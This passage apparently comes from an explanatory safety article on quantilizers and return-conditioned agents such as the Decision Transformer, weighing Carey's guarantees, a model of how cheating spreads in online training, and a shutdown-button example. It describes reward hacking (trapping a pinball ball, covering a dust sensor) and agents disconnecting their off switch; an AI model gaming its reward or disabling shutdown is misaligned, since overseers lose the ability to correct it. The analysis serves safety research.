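How hard the agent optimises depends on how the program sets the target. Marks considers a fixed return, a percentile of past returns, and a tilt towards high returns like the one Lee and colleagues used for Atari. In its simplest form, the tilt selects a trajectory τ with probability

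π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(R(τ))

where π₀ is the imitating policy and R is the return. This is also the policy that maximises the expected return minus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₀. Marks is more nervous about this option because an extreme return can outweigh any improbability. A trajectory that occurs once in a million episodes, but earns 20 more than all the others, gets a weight of e²⁰, or about 485 million. The tilted policy then selects it 99.8% of the time. Marks prefers the percentile because it resembles a quantilizer.

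### How a quantilizer limits risk

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the best fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, two of which cause an accident with a harm of 100. The agent ranks the plans without regard to accidents, so in the worst case the two dangerous plans rank highest.

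| Plans the agent picks from | Highest possible risk | Highest expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Best 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Best 10 | 20% | 20 |
| The single best | 100% | 100 |

Picking from the best tenth of plans makes each of them ten times as likely as before, so it can multiply the expected harm by at most ten. In general, picking from the best fraction q multiplies it by at most 1/q. According to MIRI, Taylor also shows that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way.

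The bound does not limit how dangerous the trusted distribution was to begin with. An agent that accepts any good enough result might build a maximiser to get it, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do this if its trusted distribution is human behaviour and people rarely would.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the conditions for a guarantee. Let U be the reward that the designer wrote down and I the part of the designer's intent that U leaves out. If I is never positive, and averages at least −k over the demonstrations, then a quantilizer satisfies

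E[U + I] ≥ E[U] − k/q

where both averages are over the quantilizer's actions. *When to use quantilization* gives the reasoning behind the condition on k: teachers may forget to penalise some failures, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes that they often make themselves.

Stronger selection can lower the guaranteed true performance. Suppose k = 1 and the demonstrations have an average written reward of 50, with the best tenth averaging 70 and the best hundredth averaging 80. The guaranteed true performance is then 49 for plain imitation, 60 for the best tenth and −20 for the best hundredth.

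The guarantee depends on I having an upper limit. Carey proves that if I has only a lower limit, the best guarantee comes from either plain imitation or full optimisation. If I has neither limit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

### What happened in three simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in which the written reward differs from what the designer wants. The last column shows how a reinforcement learning agent exploited the difference.

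| Task | Written reward | What the designer wanted | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Move forwards without falling | Leaned forwards and fell |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score well without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between bumpers |

The quantilizers cloned the fraction of human recordings that scored highest on the written reward. Chen and colleagues compared the same procedure, percentile behaviour cloning, with the Decision Transformer.

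The quantilizers had better true performance than the optimisers on all three tasks. On Hopper, cloning the best 1% was also much better than plain imitation of all the recordings, but the larger fractions helped little. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only for Video Pinball, so it doesn't explain this pattern. Carey points out that the trained networks only approximate an ideal quantilizer and learn from a limited sample of human behaviour.

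These results are good evidence that an imitator is safer than an optimiser when the reward is wrong, but weaker evidence that copying only the best recordings is better than copying them all.

### Where a requested return differs from a quantilizer

If a user asks for a return in the top tenth of the recordings, the matching recordings are a tenth of the data, so each kind of behaviour is at most ten times as common among them as in the full data. In a deterministic environment, an ideal return-conditioned policy reproduces those recordings and therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer. The Decision Transformer and percentile cloning score similarly on several benchmarks, which suggests that the two methods are close in practice.

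The bound can fail badly when outcomes depend on chance. For example, a dataset might record 100,000 days of a delivery driver's work. The driver is always on time when the road is clear, but when it is blocked, is on time only after cutting through a pedestrian area, which happened on 99 days.

| Road | Days | On time by road | On time through the pedestrian area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
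| Blocked | 99,000 | 0 | 99 |

The driver was on time on 1,099 days, or 1.1% of the total. A quantilizer that chose whole plans from the best 1.1% could use the pedestrian area on at most 9% of days. A policy conditioned on being on time uses it on 99% of days, because it applies the condition again once it sees the road. When the road is blocked, the only recordings of on-time trips are the 99 dangerous ones. Most of the recorded successes were due to luck, which the policy can't reproduce.

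Quantilizers have a similar problem when they choose one step at a time. Three choices in a row from the best tenth can make a particular sequence 1,000 times as likely. A commenter on Marks's post makes the same point about actions that each look human but together form a plan no person would follow. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, assuming that costs are independent in a certain sense, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy.

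No bound applies to a return request above the recorded range, because the data contain no behaviour for it to select. Carey proves that when the unstated part of the intent has no lower limit, any strategy that takes actions absent from the demonstrations can do arbitrarily badly. Many datasets in this field also come from half-trained agents rather than people, and there is no particular reason to trust those agents' behaviour.

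### How quickly a bad strategy could spread

An agent that only imitates people can't become much better than the best of them. Marks therefore turns to Zheng and colleagues' Online Decision Transformer, which keeps learning from its own episodes. Marks argues that such an agent would change gradually, and that a new way of cheating would at first be rare in its data, so people would have time to notice and correct it.

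To see how gradual this might be, suppose that 0.001% of the human recordings exploit an error in the score, and that these recordings always rank in the top tenth. In each round, the agent copies the top tenth of its data. Its new episodes then replace either all the data or, as Marks suggests, only half, with human recordings making up the other half.

| Round | Cheating, all data replaced | Cheating, half human data |
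|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 10% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 7% |

Cheating becomes universal in five rounds if the agent's episodes replace all the data and in seven if the human data is kept, so keeping human data delays universal cheating but doesn't prevent it. If the agent's episodes replace all the data, a supervisor who checks 100 episodes per round would probably see an example of cheating by round 3. That leaves time to intervene, provided the supervisor recognises it as cheating. But the quantilizer's bound applies to each round separately, so it offers little protection after several rounds.

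One commenter argues that the change could be immediate. If returns have averaged 100 with a spread of 15 and one episode then earns 10,000 by cheating, the commenter expects the model to estimate a much wider spread. Its estimate of a 95th-percentile return would then jump, and its behaviour would change as a result.

Marks replies that the program calculates the target from stored episodes, not from the model's beliefs about returns. If the program stores 10,000 episodes and targets the top 5%, the cheating episode is one of 500 matches. The model learns to imitate past episodes that achieved the requested return rather than to find the most reliable way to achieve it.

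For that design, Marks is right about what an ideal network would learn. But only the cheating episode would match a request for a return near 10,000. Zheng and colleagues request twice an expert's return during exploration, which is much closer to that situation than requesting the top 5% is. The objection is also stronger for designs like Lee and colleagues', in which the network's own predictions determine the target.

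To test the argument, Marks proposed training these agents in small grid worlds where cheating is possible and measuring how long the cheating takes to appear and spread. Another proposed test was whether the agent discovers a known bug in Qbert that gives unlimited points. A commenter suggested adding artificial exploits to the game NetHack. The post reports no results from any of these experiments.

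### An agent that leaves its off switch alone

Raymond D (2024) makes a related argument in *Predictive model agents are sort of corrigible*. An agent plays an Atari game in which a supervisor has a 1% chance of pressing a shutdown button, which ends play and sets the reward to zero. The agent can disconnect the button at any time. A reward maximiser would disconnect it as soon as possible, but a Decision Transformer predicts what an agent with the requested return would have done.

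With some assumed numbers, Bayes' rule shows how large the difference is. Suppose the recorded agents disconnected the button in 1% of games and always got a high return unless someone shut them down. A policy conditioned on a high return then disconnects it with probability

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0101

so the request hardly changes this behaviour. If the supervisor pressed the button in 90% of games where it worked, the probability would rise to about 9%.

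As in Russo's two-armed bandit, one round of conditioning changes little, because disconnecting the button raises the chance of success only slightly. In the 1% case, the agent would need about 457 rounds of retraining on successful episodes before it disconnected the button half the time. Stronger optimisation, through more rounds or a high guidance weight, gradually removes this protection.

The argument also depends on who made the recordings. If the recordings come from reinforcement learning agents that always disconnected the button, the Decision Transformer will disconnect it too, whatever target it is given.

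### Whether good prediction requires a goal-directed agent

The argument from imitation assumes that a predictor has no goal of its own. But a network that accurately predicts a strong chess player's moves in new positions may have to work out which moves would win. If the recorded agents plan, predicting them well could require the network to plan too. On this view, a user who trains a predictor still gets a goal-directed agent, and requesting a high return brings out the most capable agent the network can imitate.

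One commenter under Marks's post expects larger models to do more of this implicit planning. Marks replies that even a network that plans internally should use that planning to produce behaviour typical of the requested return, not to maximise return. That answer concerns the training objective, and Marks acknowledges that a network could still learn some other objective and perform well in training for that reason.

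*Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents* goes further, claiming that this kind of training can turn a language model into an agent that follows evidential decision theory, which means choosing the action that would be the best news about the outcome. This claim is too strong for an ordinary Decision Transformer, whose choices also depend on the recorded agent's habits, as the junction example showed. It fits the Trajectory Transformer's reward-seeking search better.

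Online training could strengthen goal-directedness. A model trained on fixed recordings has to predict both weak and strong behaviour, but one that repeatedly trains on its own best episodes can lose that variety to gain higher returns. This may be why Zheng and colleagues' Hopper agent responded less to its target after online training. But a fixed set of good habits would produce the same result, so the weaker response doesn't show that the agent started to plan.

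Joseph Bloom's one-layer network showed no evidence of search, but it is weak evidence about large models. A better test would change the environment so that the behavior in the training data no longer achieves the requested return but a new plan would. An agent that found the new plan when given a high target would be doing more than imitating.

### High scores earned by unwanted means

A return token refers to the measured return, so a request for a high return also selects behaviour that raised the measurement without doing what the designer wanted. Suppose 10,000 recordings of a cleaning robot have scores from a dust sensor. In ten of them, the robot got the maximum score of 100 by covering the sensor.

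| Score requested, at least | Honest matches | Matches with a covered sensor | Share with a covered sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 80 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 95 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

This supports the case for moderate targets, because a target of 50 mostly selects actual cleaning. But the user needs to know how high a score cleaning alone can earn, which is difficult if the sensor is the only source of information. If no recorded robot ever covered the sensor, the model would have no examples of that behaviour to select, although an optimiser could still discover it.

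Chen and colleagues warned in the original Decision Transformer paper that, because the model acts by conditioning on desired returns, people with bad intentions could design rewards that produce unintended behaviour. In the sensor example, a flawed measurement is enough to cause such behaviour, even if nobody has bad intentions.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) illustrate the general problem with a model that predicts what a camera in a vault will show. A user can condition the model on the camera showing a diamond, but not on the diamond being there. The condition would also be met if a thief had taken the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The model infers the state of the world most likely to have led to the observation, which may not be the one the user had in mind.

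That inference also depends on what the model has learned. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model is told that Evan Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. If it has learned little about him, it might infer that he went home to his family, but if it has learned that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that there had been an earthquake. A condition that selects harmless behaviour from one model may therefore select something else from a model that has learned more, so testing the weaker model isn't enough.

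Their main concern is that a model might predict the output of another AI system without the user realising it. For example, a request for research far better than any person has produced might make an AI author more likely than a human one, and that AI might have harmful aims. They recommend choosing conditions that make a human author likely. With such care, they consider conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from large language models. This 2023 judgement rests on argument and concerns models with broad knowledge of the world, whereas a Decision Transformer trained only on Hopper has learned only different ways of hopping.
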